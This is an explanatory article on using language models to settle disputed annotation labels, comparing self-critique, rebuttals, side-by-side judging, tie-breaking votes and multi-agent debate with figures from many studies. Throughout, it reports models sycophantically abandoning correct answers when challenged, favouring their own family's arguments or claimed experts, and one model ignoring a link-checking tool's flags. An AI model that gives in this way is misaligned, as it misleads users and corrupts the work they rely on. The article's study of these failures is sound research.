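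The accuracy of the two models probably matters too. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solve 500 arithmetic problems again with the other's worked solution in view. Llama 3.2, the better solver, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Each model made the final decision on its own answers, so this isn't quite a cross-check.

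The doubling of kappa in the tutoring project may overstate the improvement, because Gemini helped to build the reference labels. Those labels include any mistakes that Gemini and the human researcher both made. On those items, a check that moved labels towards the ones Gemini tends to give would raise kappa even though it made the labels wrong.

A second problem is that the first-pass scores look oddly low. Gemini's labels from the reference-building stage match the final reference on about 1,647 utterances (87.6%). These are the 1,380 on which it agreed with the researcher and about 267 of the 501 that the blinded reviewer settled. With eleven labels, this match rate would normally mean a kappa of roughly 0.8 or more. Yet in the experiment, the three models averaged 0.32 before checking, and none consistently beat the others. Some of the gap may come from averaging kappa over tutor moves,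 which gives rare moves as much weight as common ones. But the experiment's first pass may also have been much weaker than the one that produced Gemini's reference labels. If so, part of the gain from self-critique was accuracy that a better first prompt would have produced anyway. Gemini's kappa of 0.77 after self-critique is consistent with this explanation.

The figures for individual models also seem inconsistent. If Gemini reached 0.77 and GPT-5 reached 0.73, an average of 0.64 implies about 0.42 for Claude, but the paper puts all three above 0.60. The paper also reports kappa without repair and break rates, so readers can't tell how many correct labels the checks made wrong.

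Finally, a higher kappa shows only that labels moved towards this reference. In Liu and colleagues' study, a blinded expert liked model and human coding about equally, although the models' codes differed from the humans' more than the humans' differed from each other. On a scale where 1 means identical, models averaged 0.30 with human coders, and the humans averaged 0.52 with each other. The improvement in the tutoring project is too large to dismiss, but a doubling probably overstates what self-critique would add to a well-prompted annotator.

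### A critic with a list of known mistakes

*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* gives the checking model much more guidance. GPT-4o applied six codes to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software, discuss how well projects are doing. It gave a yes-or-no label and a short rationale for each code. One of the researchers then audited 60 positive labels per code and found that between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the code, although the labels had looked good on a small test set.

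Nearly all the mistakes were either misinterpretations, where the email doesn't meet the code's definition, or meta-discussions, where people debate a criterion without applying it to the project. For example, people might argue over whether a policy is a requirement without discussing whether the project complies with it.

The researchers wrote both error types into a prompt for a second GPT-4o call, which rechecked the positive labels for the four codes with the most errors. The prompt has these parts:

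- A role: the model is an expert reviewer of another AI's coding decisions.
- Definitions of the two error types, including cases that don't count as errors.
- Rules for deciding whether an error overturns the label.
- For two of the codes, extra warnings. The one for Mentor Engagement, which covers how involved a project's mentors are, tells the critic to be suspicious when authors merely mention that they are mentors.
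- The material to check, which consists of the code's definition, the email and the first call's rationale.
- A format for the answer: a brief analysis, then a verdict and the error type.

One rule is meant to keep the critic from rejecting too many labels. The first call may label an email positive if any statement in it meets the definition, so the critic should overturn the label only if every reason given for it fails. Suppose the rationale for Mentor Engagement cites two statements, one in which the email's author mentions being a mentor and one that praises the mentors for reviewing every release. The label is right because the second statement meets the definition, even though the first doesn't. Without an explicit rule, GPT-4o tended to reject such labels because of the one bad reason. The researchers therefore stated the rule twice, the second time as "One error shall never negate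 a strong valid statement of project status", but the critic still sometimes broke it.

The paper gives the critic's results as rates, which correspond to these counts in the audited samples:

| Code | Wrong positives rejected | Right positives rejected | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor Engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and Market | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
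| Cultural Alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy Compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Across the four codes, the critic corrected 76% of the wrong positive labels and wrongly changed 8% of the right ones. F1 gains ranged from 0.04 to 0.25. These rates are far better than those of most unguided checks, but the test was favourable because the researchers appear to have drawn the error types from the same audited labels on which they scored the critic. The F1 figures also rely on those labels, because the new random sample of 150 emails contained few positives. For Mentor Engagement, the number of positive labels in that sample fell from seven to five.

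Rechecking only positive labels saves money when positives are rare, as they were here, at 15% of first-pass labels. But when two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no code, the critic can then resolve the disagreement only by changing the yes to a no. If it upholds the yes, the item stays contested unless the project has decided beforehand that an upheld yes wins. For codes with many missed positives, the paper suggests also checking the negative labels and changing a no to a yes if the email contains any valid reason for a yes.

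### What a critique has to add

Unlike the first call, the Apache critic had a list of mistakes that people had found. One explanation for the mixed record of self-critique is that it helps when the model gets something new, such as a rule, an error list, a source or a tool, and does little when the model is only asked to look again. This would fit the earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't improve a codebook by itself but could with experts' labels and reasons.

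Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested a version of this idea by measuring separately how well models find mistakes and how well they fix them. They collected step-by-step solutions to puzzles and had people mark the first wrong step, with almost unanimous agreement. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. But when PaLM 2 was given the location, it repaired between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, and broke at most 11% of its right ones. With a randomly chosen location, it repaired between 5% and 22% and broke between 7% and 16%, so most of the improvement came from knowing where the mistake was. Even with the correct location, the repair and breakage rates for one of the tasks would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower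 an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

Access to the source can prevent needless changes. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compares the correction of speech transcripts with and without the recording. When a model rechecked its own transcripts from the text alone, it introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts in three collections, compared with 1.0% to 2.6% when it had the audio. It also fixed slightly fewer errors with the audio, so the recording helped mainly by stopping the model from changing correct text.

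New material isn't enough if the model doesn't act on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes models that check their citations with a tool for testing web links. After checking, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead. In preliminary tests, the figure for GPT-5-nano was 7.5%, because it called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. New material can also do harm. Reitich had a model revise 357 working programs, and the number it broke rose from 28 to 100 when it was given extra material from another model.

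Self-critique sometimes works well without new facts, which is harder for the explanation to account for. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic problems that required setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after self-critique, as it corrected almost three-quarters of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. Finding a solution to such a problem is hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions in turn. The review prompt spelled out that procedure and the first prompt had not, so even here the second call added some guidance.

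The gains mostly disappear where checking is no easier than answering. On a set of harder multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired about 20% of its wrong answers and broke about 38% of its right ones. Gemini 3 Pro repaired 25% and broke under 4% on those questions, but it gained only about one point because it had already answered 84.0% correctly. Self-critique raised the five models' average accuracy by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles, but lowered it by 3.4 points on recognising sarcasm and 4.3 on recommending films. Labelling a tutor's intention is probably closer to recognising sarcasm than to solving a puzzle.

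So a critique seems to need a better way of telling right from wrong than the annotator had the first time, which can come from new information or a simple checking procedure. A general request to reconsider the label for "What next?" provides neither. Asking whether the tutor has already split the problem into steps, and whether the question asks for the student's reasons, at least gives the model facts to look up in the transcript.

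Newer models still have this problem. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra, on choosing the best of four designs for a computer system. A deliberately flawed simulator recommended one design, but the flaw made the recommendation wrong only in some cases. After choosing, each model reviewed its choice and named any flaw it thought important. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and spoiled 10 correct ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15. GPT-6 Astra did well from the start and improved mainly by accepting sound recommendations it had first rejected.

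Some of these models read new evidence during the review. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed part of the simulator's code in only 4% of first turns, but in 80% of conversations by the end, so part of its improvement may come from evidence it had initially skipped. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. An annotator can likewise critique its label accurately and still choose the wrong label.

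If a critique works because it contains a useful rule, putting that rule in the first prompt might work just as well. Huang and colleagues tested this on a task from the Self-Refine paper, in which a model writes sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt didn't clearly require every word, but the feedback prompt had the model identify missing ones. With those prompts, self-critique raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues told the model in the first prompt to include every word, coverage was 81.8% before self-critique and 75.1% after it.

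Neither annotation project ran the same comparison. The Apache researchers give a reason for keeping the error list in a second call, which is that the first call can label generously to miss few positives and the second can then be strict about a much smaller set. But GPT-4o might have avoided many of the same mistakes if the first prompt had warned it about them.

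## Showing an annotator the rival label

A self-critique doesn't use the fact that a second model read the same item and chose a different label. That disagreement is some evidence that the first label is wrong, and showing the annotator the rival label also narrows its task. If the annotator labelled "What next?" as Scaffolding and the second model chose Prompting, the annotator only has to compare those two labels rather than look for mistakes in general.

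There are two main ways to show an annotator the rival label. A rebuttal continues the annotator's original conversation. After the model has answered "Scaffolding", the next message tells it that the label should be Prompting, with or without reasons. In side-by-side judging, a new call gives the model the utterance, the codebook and both labels, and asks which label fits. Both methods give the model nearly the same information, but in a rebuttal one label is the model's own earlier answer and the other comes from someone who objects to it. Models often react to the objection as well as to the label.

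### Giving way to disagreement

Sycophantic revision is a change of label made only because someone disagreed. It is hard to spot in a single case, because a model may write "on reflection, you're right" whether it has noticed a real mistake or merely given in. Researchers therefore compare how often a model changes its right answers with how often it changes its wrong ones.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test called the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a scripted user then challenged every answer without offering another. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 points when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" GPT-4 changed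 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

A challenge that names no rival label gives the model no alternative to compare with its own answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges lead models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, got a similar result with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their initially right answers, respectively, for wrong ones, and corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. If a project uses a rebuttal at all, the rebuttal should name the other label.

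Many newer models still change their answers too easily when another assistant disagrees. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to answer it. Another assistant, described as a specialist, then gave the opposite answer without reasons. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, lost 1.9 to 16.1 points of accuracy. In a smaller test of four newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash also lost accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

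These losses look worse for adjudication than they are. The second assistant objected to every answer, and most answers were right, so a model had to change wrong answers roughly five to nine times as often as right ones to break even. Apart from Claude Opus 4.8, the proprietary models had ratios of only 1.1 to 2.9. As with self-critique, the break-even ratio is much lower on contested items, so a model that does badly when all its labels are challenged could still gain from rebuttals on those items, if it changes right and wrong answers at the same rates there.

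Seeing a rival label may sway an annotator more on contested items, because those are more likely to be close calls. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, mostly on short moral dilemmas. It compared each challenge to a model's answer with the same transcript without the challenge. Across the ten models it pooled, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly than on those where it always gave the same answer. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points overall but by 91.7 on its ten closest calls.

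The effect of each kind of challenge also varies by model. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38.1 points, while a hedged complaint that named no alternative moved it by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more after the hedged complaint (21.7 points) than after the opposing opinion (13.1). Claude Opus 5 barely moved in either case. A model's response to "Are you sure?" therefore does little to predict how it will react to a rival label.

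The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or giving in. Both models often changed their answers, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 would make a good adjudicator, because it often redid the calculation when challenged. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under most of the politely worded challenges, and 85–94% of those replies ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without any working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

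This is also a reason to be careful with instructions to stand firm. Tang and Lin tried an "evidence gate", a prompt meant to stop changes that the evidence doesn't support. It cut harmful changes from 171 to 76 when the rival was a bare answer, but helped less when the rival came with an argument. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that stopping a model from giving up right answers without new information can make it worse at correcting wrong ones when evidence arrives.

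The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the annotator changed its label. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies that 14 models gave to user challenges. About a third contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. A labelling script should therefore read the final label from a fixed field and ignore the rest of the reply.

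### One rival, seven presentations

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, directly compared rebuttals with side-by-side judging. Eight models (GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three Llama models) answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets covering everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, the researchers collected questions that another model had answered differently, and used that other model's reasoning as the challenge. These pairs resemble real contested items more than scripted objections do, because the challenge came from an attempt to answer the question correctly.

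They chose the pairs so that the original answer was right about half the time, leaving roughly 330 to 590 pairs per model. They then presented the same rival answers in seven ways. The table shows averages over the eight models. Net correction is the repair rate minus the break rate, and any small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| How the model met the rival answer | Adopted it | Repair rate | Break rate | Net correction |
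|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side judging | 43.6% | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 56.1% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21.1 |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning removed | 43.3% | 51.9% | 34.3% | 17.6 |
| Rebuttal with the answer only, neutrally worded | 24.1% | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is X." | 53.8% | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22.0 |
| Short remark on where the two arguments diverge | 48.6% | 58.8% | 38.1% | 20.8 |
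| "The answer should be X." | 84.5% | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17.1 |

The clearest evidence of sycophantic revision comes from comparing the two presentations that contain only an answer. Models adopted the answer 24.1% of the time when the neutral version asked them to weigh it against their earlier analysis, and 84.5% of the time when told "The answer should be X," which gives no more evidence. The repair rate rose by 61 points and the break rate by 59, so almost all the extra changes were indiscriminate.

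Newer models are also vulnerable to flat assertions. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on image questions that the models had answered correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer 57.9% of the time on average when the first prompt simply stated it, 45.1% of the time when the user claimed authority, and about 24% of the time when the user stressed how certain they were.

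The reasons behind an answer carry information. In Kim and Khashabi's neutral rebuttals, net correction rose from 15.2 points with the answer alone to 21.1 with the full reasoning. But the break rate also rose, from 16.4% to 45.2%, because a model can find a good case for a wrong answer convincing. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested this without any user expressing disagreement, by showing models an argument for a wrong option on exam questions they had just answered correctly. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its right answers and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%. GPT-5.1, one of the harder models to sway, also wrote the largest share of the most effective wrong arguments. A strong annotator's rationale may therefore be persuasive even when its label is wrong.

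Side-by-side judging had the best net correction in Kim and Khashabi's study, at 24.6 points. They describe this as a net accuracy gain, but accuracy rises by only about half as much, because half the answers start out wrong and judging can repair only those and break only the rest. At the average repair and break rates, accuracy rises from 50% to 62.3%.

The advantage of judging over a full rebuttal is also uneven. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o mini adopted the rival label more often when judging (46.1%) than after a full rebuttal (37.6%), and it changed more right answers to wrong ones. Most of the average advantage comes from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, the two models that adopted the rival label most often after a full rebuttal (86.0% and 77.9%). Llama 3.3 70B's net correction was 26.3 points when judging and 11.3 after a full rebuttal. Across the six models other than the two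 Llama models, net correction was about the same in both formats, at 22 to 23 points.

A fresh call is still the better default. It changed fewer right answers to wrong ones in seven of the eight models, which matters more the more accurate the annotator is. It is also safer for a project that doesn't know whether its model switches labels easily when challenged.

### When to leave the label alone

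Even the best of these formats can do harm. Let *a* be the share of contested items on which the annotator's original label is right. Using the repair and break rates as in the self-critique calculation, judging beats keeping the original label if

(1 − *a*) × 0.557 > *a* × 0.311

which means *a* must be below 0.557 / (0.557 + 0.311), or about 64%.

Judging also stops being useful when *a* is too low. When only two labels are possible, always taking the rival's label is right on 1 − *a* of the contested items, and judging beats that only if *a* is above about 39%. At these rates, judging is worth running only when the two annotators are fairly close in accuracy on the items they disagree on.

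Judging contested items is better than keeping the more accurate annotator's label only when the two annotators are close in accuracy. In the running example, the annotators agree and are right on 78% of 10,000 items and disagree on 14%. If one annotator is right on 64% of the contested items, its overall accuracy is 87% and the other's is 83%. That four-point gap is enough to make keeping the better annotator's label as good as judging. If the two are equally accurate, judging raises overall accuracy from 85% to 86.7%, a modest gain given that resolving every disagreement correctly would raise it to 92%.

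The upper limit varies by model, from 57% for GPT-4.1 nano to 75% for GPT-4.1. It also varies by format, from about 55% for "The answer should be X" to about 60% for a full rebuttal and about 66% for the neutral answer-only rebuttal. The neutral rebuttal has the highest limit because it changes so few right answers to wrong ones. But it also corrects few wrong answers, so at *a* = 50% it adds under 8 points on the contested items, compared with about 12 for judging.

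Real disagreements are less favourable than the ones in the study because both labels can be wrong. Whenever the original answer was wrong, Kim and Khashabi chose a challenger that was right, so adopting the rival always fixed the error. Among the contested peer-review claims described earlier, GPT-5-mini was right on 49.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 42.5% and neither on 8.1%. If GPT-5-mini had judged between the two labels at the study's average rates, it would have kept 34.0% of the claims right and repaired another 23.7%, for a total of about 58%. That is still higher than 49.4%, but the wrong rivals lower the effective repair rate to about 47% and the break-even point to about 60%.

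The rates come from 2024 and 2025 models answering multiple-choice questions. A current model following a codebook may do much better, or it may do worse if the labels depend on a tutor's intention, so the 64% is an example of the calculation, not a threshold to copy.

### A third model as tie-breaker

A third model has no earlier answer to defend or abandon. It can label the item without seeing the other two labels and add a vote. This keeps its reading separate from the other two, but may not produce a majority when there are many possible labels. Alternatively, it can judge the two labels side by side. This nearly always produces a decision, but the model may be swayed by whatever makes one label look better than the other.

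The value of a blind vote depends on how many errors the third model shares with the first two. In the running example, each annotator makes 1,500 errors, and they have 800 in common. Suppose the third model is equally accurate and also shares 800 errors with each of them, including 500 that all three make. On the contested items, it repeats 300 of the first annotator's errors and 300 of the second's, so it is right on 800 of 1,400, or 57%. If all three shared 600 errors instead of 500, it would be right on 71%. If its errors were independent of theirs, it would be right on 85%. A third vote from a similar model may therefore be only slightly better than a coin flip on the contested items, where the project needs it.

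Islam and colleagues used this kind of vote to label their results. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply's reasoning had given in to the user, whether its final answer had, and at what stage the reasoning first went wrong. When they differed on any of these, Gemini 3 Flash cast a third vote. This happened in 23.2% of single-turn cases and 19.8% of multi-turn cases.

The three judges came from different companies and were also among the five models under test, so the researchers checked whether they favoured their own families and found no systematic preference. The ranking of the kinds of pressure stayed the same on cases where the first two judges agreed. On 200 randomly chosen replies, the automatic labels for the two yes-or-no questions matched individual human annotators about as well as the humans matched each other, with kappas of 0.83–0.93 and 0.84–0.91. However,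 most of a random sample would be uncontested, so these figures are weak evidence of how often Gemini's deciding vote was right. Agreement was lower on where the reasoning first went wrong, a question with five possible answers, on which all three judges could disagree.

A third model that sees both labels has biases of its own, including sensitivity to their order. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when a prompt contains conflicting documents, text near the beginning has a disproportionate influence on the answer. The label shown first may have a similar advantage.

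The effect of length is less predictable. Kim and Khashabi cite earlier work in which models preferred longer answers of similar quality. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the effect varied by model. Lengthening a wrong argument from one sentence to ten raised the share of right answers that Qwen3.5-4B gave up from 61.4% to 71.9%, but had no clear effect on GPT-5.1. Teams rarely know how their judge responds to length, so it is safer to keep the two rationales about equally long.

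A judge may also favor its own family's reasoning, even when the author isn't named. GPT-5.1 gave up 21.3% of its right answers after reading its own ten-sentence arguments and 15.5% after reading other models'. It may favor a familiar style, but its arguments were also unusually effective on the other models, so they may just have been better. When Nikeghbal and colleagues told each of the seven models that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, all seven gave up more right answers, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

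Claims of expertise have a similar effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models conflicting advice from a person and another model. When models changed their answers, the odds that they moved towards the person's answer were about 14 times higher if the person was called an expert rather than a friend. Tang and Lin gave models the same two-sentence argument from an anonymous assistant and from a specialist. Attributing it to the specialist made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. The effect was smaller in the four newer models, at 2.0 points when pooled. Telling an annotator which label came from the stronger model could lead to the same mistake.

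### Writing the comparison prompt

For "What next?", a prompt that avoids most of these problems could look like this:

> Two coders gave different labels to the tutor's last utterance. Decide which label the codebook supports.
>
> Transcript: (the preceding turns, ending with "What next?")
>
> Codebook: (all eleven definitions in full, with their examples and rules)
>
> Label 1: Scaffolding. Reason: the tutor has just split the equation into steps and is asking for the next one.
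>
> Label 2: Prompting. Reason: the codebook gives "What's your next step?" as an example of this label.
>
> Quote the words in the transcript and the rule in the codebook that decide the case. Then answer Label 1, Label 2 or Neither. If you answer Neither, name the label that fits and quote its rule.

Both labels go into a fresh call, so neither appears as the judge's previous answer. The prompt leaves out the models' names, their confidence and any vote count. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues likewise hid the model names from the person who settled their contested claims, and they randomised the order of the labels.

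Each reason is one sentence and points to something the judge can check. Kim and Khashabi gave their judge longer reasoning, so their results don't show whether short reasons work as well. But short reasons leave less room for a fluent defence of a wrong label, and a team could compare short and long reasons on a few dozen items whose labels it trusts.

The judge needs the full codebook because the deciding rule may not be in either candidate label's definition, and because it can't sensibly answer "Neither" without seeing the other labels. If the codebook has no rule for a question in the middle of a sequence of steps, asking the judge for a quotation should help expose the gap.

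The prompt asks the judge to choose a label rather than answer a yes-or-no question such as "Is Scaffolding correct?" Huang and Zhang found that yes-or-no questions introduced a small bias of their own, and that pushback often shifted models towards "no" however the question was phrased. The largest shift on the moral dilemmas was 26.4 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The project should run every comparison twice, with the labels and their reasons swapped the second time. If Scaffolding wins in both positions, the result stands. If the judge chooses whichever label comes first, the two runs give different results and the item stays contested. With only one run, the project would have recorded that preference as a decision about the utterance. Swapping doesn't catch every bias, since a judge that favours the longer reason or the style of its own model family will usually do so in both orders.

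"Neither" is for items that both annotators got wrong. The option doesn't have to produce many new labels. On the simpler of the two tasks in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, the adjudicator could propose its own answer, but 94% of its outputs copied an annotator's. On the harder task, only 53% did. For a codebook with many overlapping labels, it is therefore reasonable to accept "Neither" only when both runs name the same replacement and quote a rule that supports it.

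## Letting the annotators discuss over several rounds

A discussion lets the annotators reply to each other, unlike side-by-side judging, where a model reads both annotators' reasons once. If one annotator labels "What next?" as Scaffolding because the tutor has just split an equation into steps, the other can object that the student finished the last of those steps two turns earlier. The first can then check the transcript and change its label. But each extra round is also another chance for an annotator to give in, so the two may end up agreeing without having found a better reason for the label.

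### How a discussion runs

The usual name for the method is multi-agent debate. The name also covers an older idea, in which models argue before a judge who may be human, but many experiments follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set it out in detail. Applied to a contested item, it goes like this:

1. Each annotator labels the item and writes a rationale without seeing the other's work.
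2. Each annotator then receives the other's label and rationale along with its own, and gives an updated label with reasons. The standard prompt asks it to treat the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice".
3. The exchange repeats until the labels match or the annotators reach a fixed limit, usually between two and five rounds.
4. A final rule picks the label. Groups of three or more usually take a majority vote. If two annotators still differ, the project has to call in a judge or leave the item contested.

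As with self-critique and rebuttals, an annotation project needs discussion only for contested items. Most experiments use discussion on every question, so their overall accuracy figures may understate how well it would work for adjudication.

### Why counting answers doesn't help

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that discussion doesn't change expected accuracy if the agents only count each other's answers. In the paper's model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer.

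Suppose an annotator's weights are 3 for the correct label and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the correct label is 3/5, or 0.6. It sees the label of a peer who is also right 60% of the time. If the peer is right, the weights become 4 to 2 and the belief rises to 0.667. If the peer is wrong, they become 3 to 3 and the belief falls to 0.5. The expected belief is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

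which is where it started. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale: whatever has happened so far, the expected next value equals the current one. Choi and colleagues compare it to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls can drift a long way in any one urn, but across many urns the average share stays the same.

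The theorem assumes that agents ignore the reasons behind an answer, give every answer the same weight, and do no fresh checking. It also assumes that the agents an annotator observes have, on average, the same belief in the correct answer as the annotator does.

Even without that last assumption, pairing a strong annotator with a weak one gains nothing on average if they only count labels. Suppose the peer has weights of 4 to 1 and is right 80% of the time. After one exchange, the weaker annotator's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633, but the stronger one's falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so their average stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for groups of unequal agents.

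Counting votes is even less useful when two annotators disagree, because each label has one vote. Anything a discussion adds has to come from the reasons the annotators give.

Discussion can also make a group's vote less accurate even when each member stays as accurate as before. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

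The experiments are consistent with this. Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer questions from seven tests and compared a vote on the initial answers with a vote after discussion. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Vote, no discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

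The individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The seven tests included one labelling task, predicting which chatbot responses people preferred, but every method scored close to 50% on it, so it provides little evidence about annotation.

Choi and colleagues also tried biasing the discussion towards correct answers. When they froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, Qwen2.5-7B reached 82.9% after five rounds, but this requires reference labels. It reached 75.2% when agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and 75.8% when they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules beat ordinary discussion but not the initial vote, and neither works for two annotators who disagree.

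### What can make a discussion informative

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the theorem as a boundary case and ask when it would no longer hold. In their model, an agent counts answers but also adds weight for evidence about them. This evidence raises the agent's belief in the correct answer only if that answer's share of the new weight is larger than the agent's current belief in it.

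Suppose the reasons in a discussion add 3 units of weight to the correct label and 1 to the wrong one. An annotator that starts with weights of 3 for the correct label and 2 for the wrong one ends with 6 and 3, so its belief in the correct label rises from 0.6 to 0.667. An annotator that starts with 9 and 1 ends with 12 and 2, so its belief falls from 0.9 to 0.857. The same arguments help an unsure annotator but hurt one that was nearly certain of the right label, which is another reason to limit discussion to contested items.

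Confidence can provide such evidence if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If right answers therefore count double, the annotator in the first example expects its belief to rise from 0.6 to about 0.629. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result and trained two small models to state calibrated confidence and use it. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.2% across eight test scores, compared with 72.6% for a vote without discussion and 69.1% for ordinary debate. Training can also improve how an agent evaluates what it reads. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs drift towards the truth if an agent's private critique of the discussion gives the correct answer more weight than the agent gave it before.

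Another line of theory is more optimistic about discussion between untrained models. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) contrast the theorem with a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, in which one good response can move the whole group towards the correct answer if it fits that answer better than it fits any alternative. When two annotators disagree on an item with two possible labels, one of them must be right, but its rationale may be no more convincing than the other's.

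Using different models doesn't ensure that the better rationale wins. Wynn and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in groups of three and compared votes before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 15 of 21 combinations of group and test. On MMLU's exam questions, a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. Mixing models can help, though, as a group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same test.

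Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the balance of gains and losses:

gain over the vote = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*

*H* is the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer but the vote is wrong, and *R* is the share of these that the discussion corrects. *N* is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and *I* is the share of these on which an agent reaches it later. *V* is the share of questions on which the vote is already right, and *L* is the share of these on which the discussion makes the answer wrong.

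With two annotators, the better annotator's label can replace the vote. If only two labels are possible, one annotator is always right on a contested item, so *N* is zero and the formula reduces to the balance of repairs and breaks already used for self-critique.

Zhao and colleagues built groups of four agents from Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, mostly by making small random changes to the models' weights. Applying their final decision step to the initial answers raised average accuracy only from 76.09% to 76.45%, while applying it after three rounds of debate raised it to 78.52%. The debate rounds therefore added about two points, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading other agents' reasons from the effect of trying again.

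In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues kept the candidate answers fixed and changed only the rationales. They took right and wrong rationales from earlier debates, removed every mention of an answer and matched them for length. On both tests, both models favoured the correct answer more when given right rationales than when given wrong ones, so they were not just counting answers.

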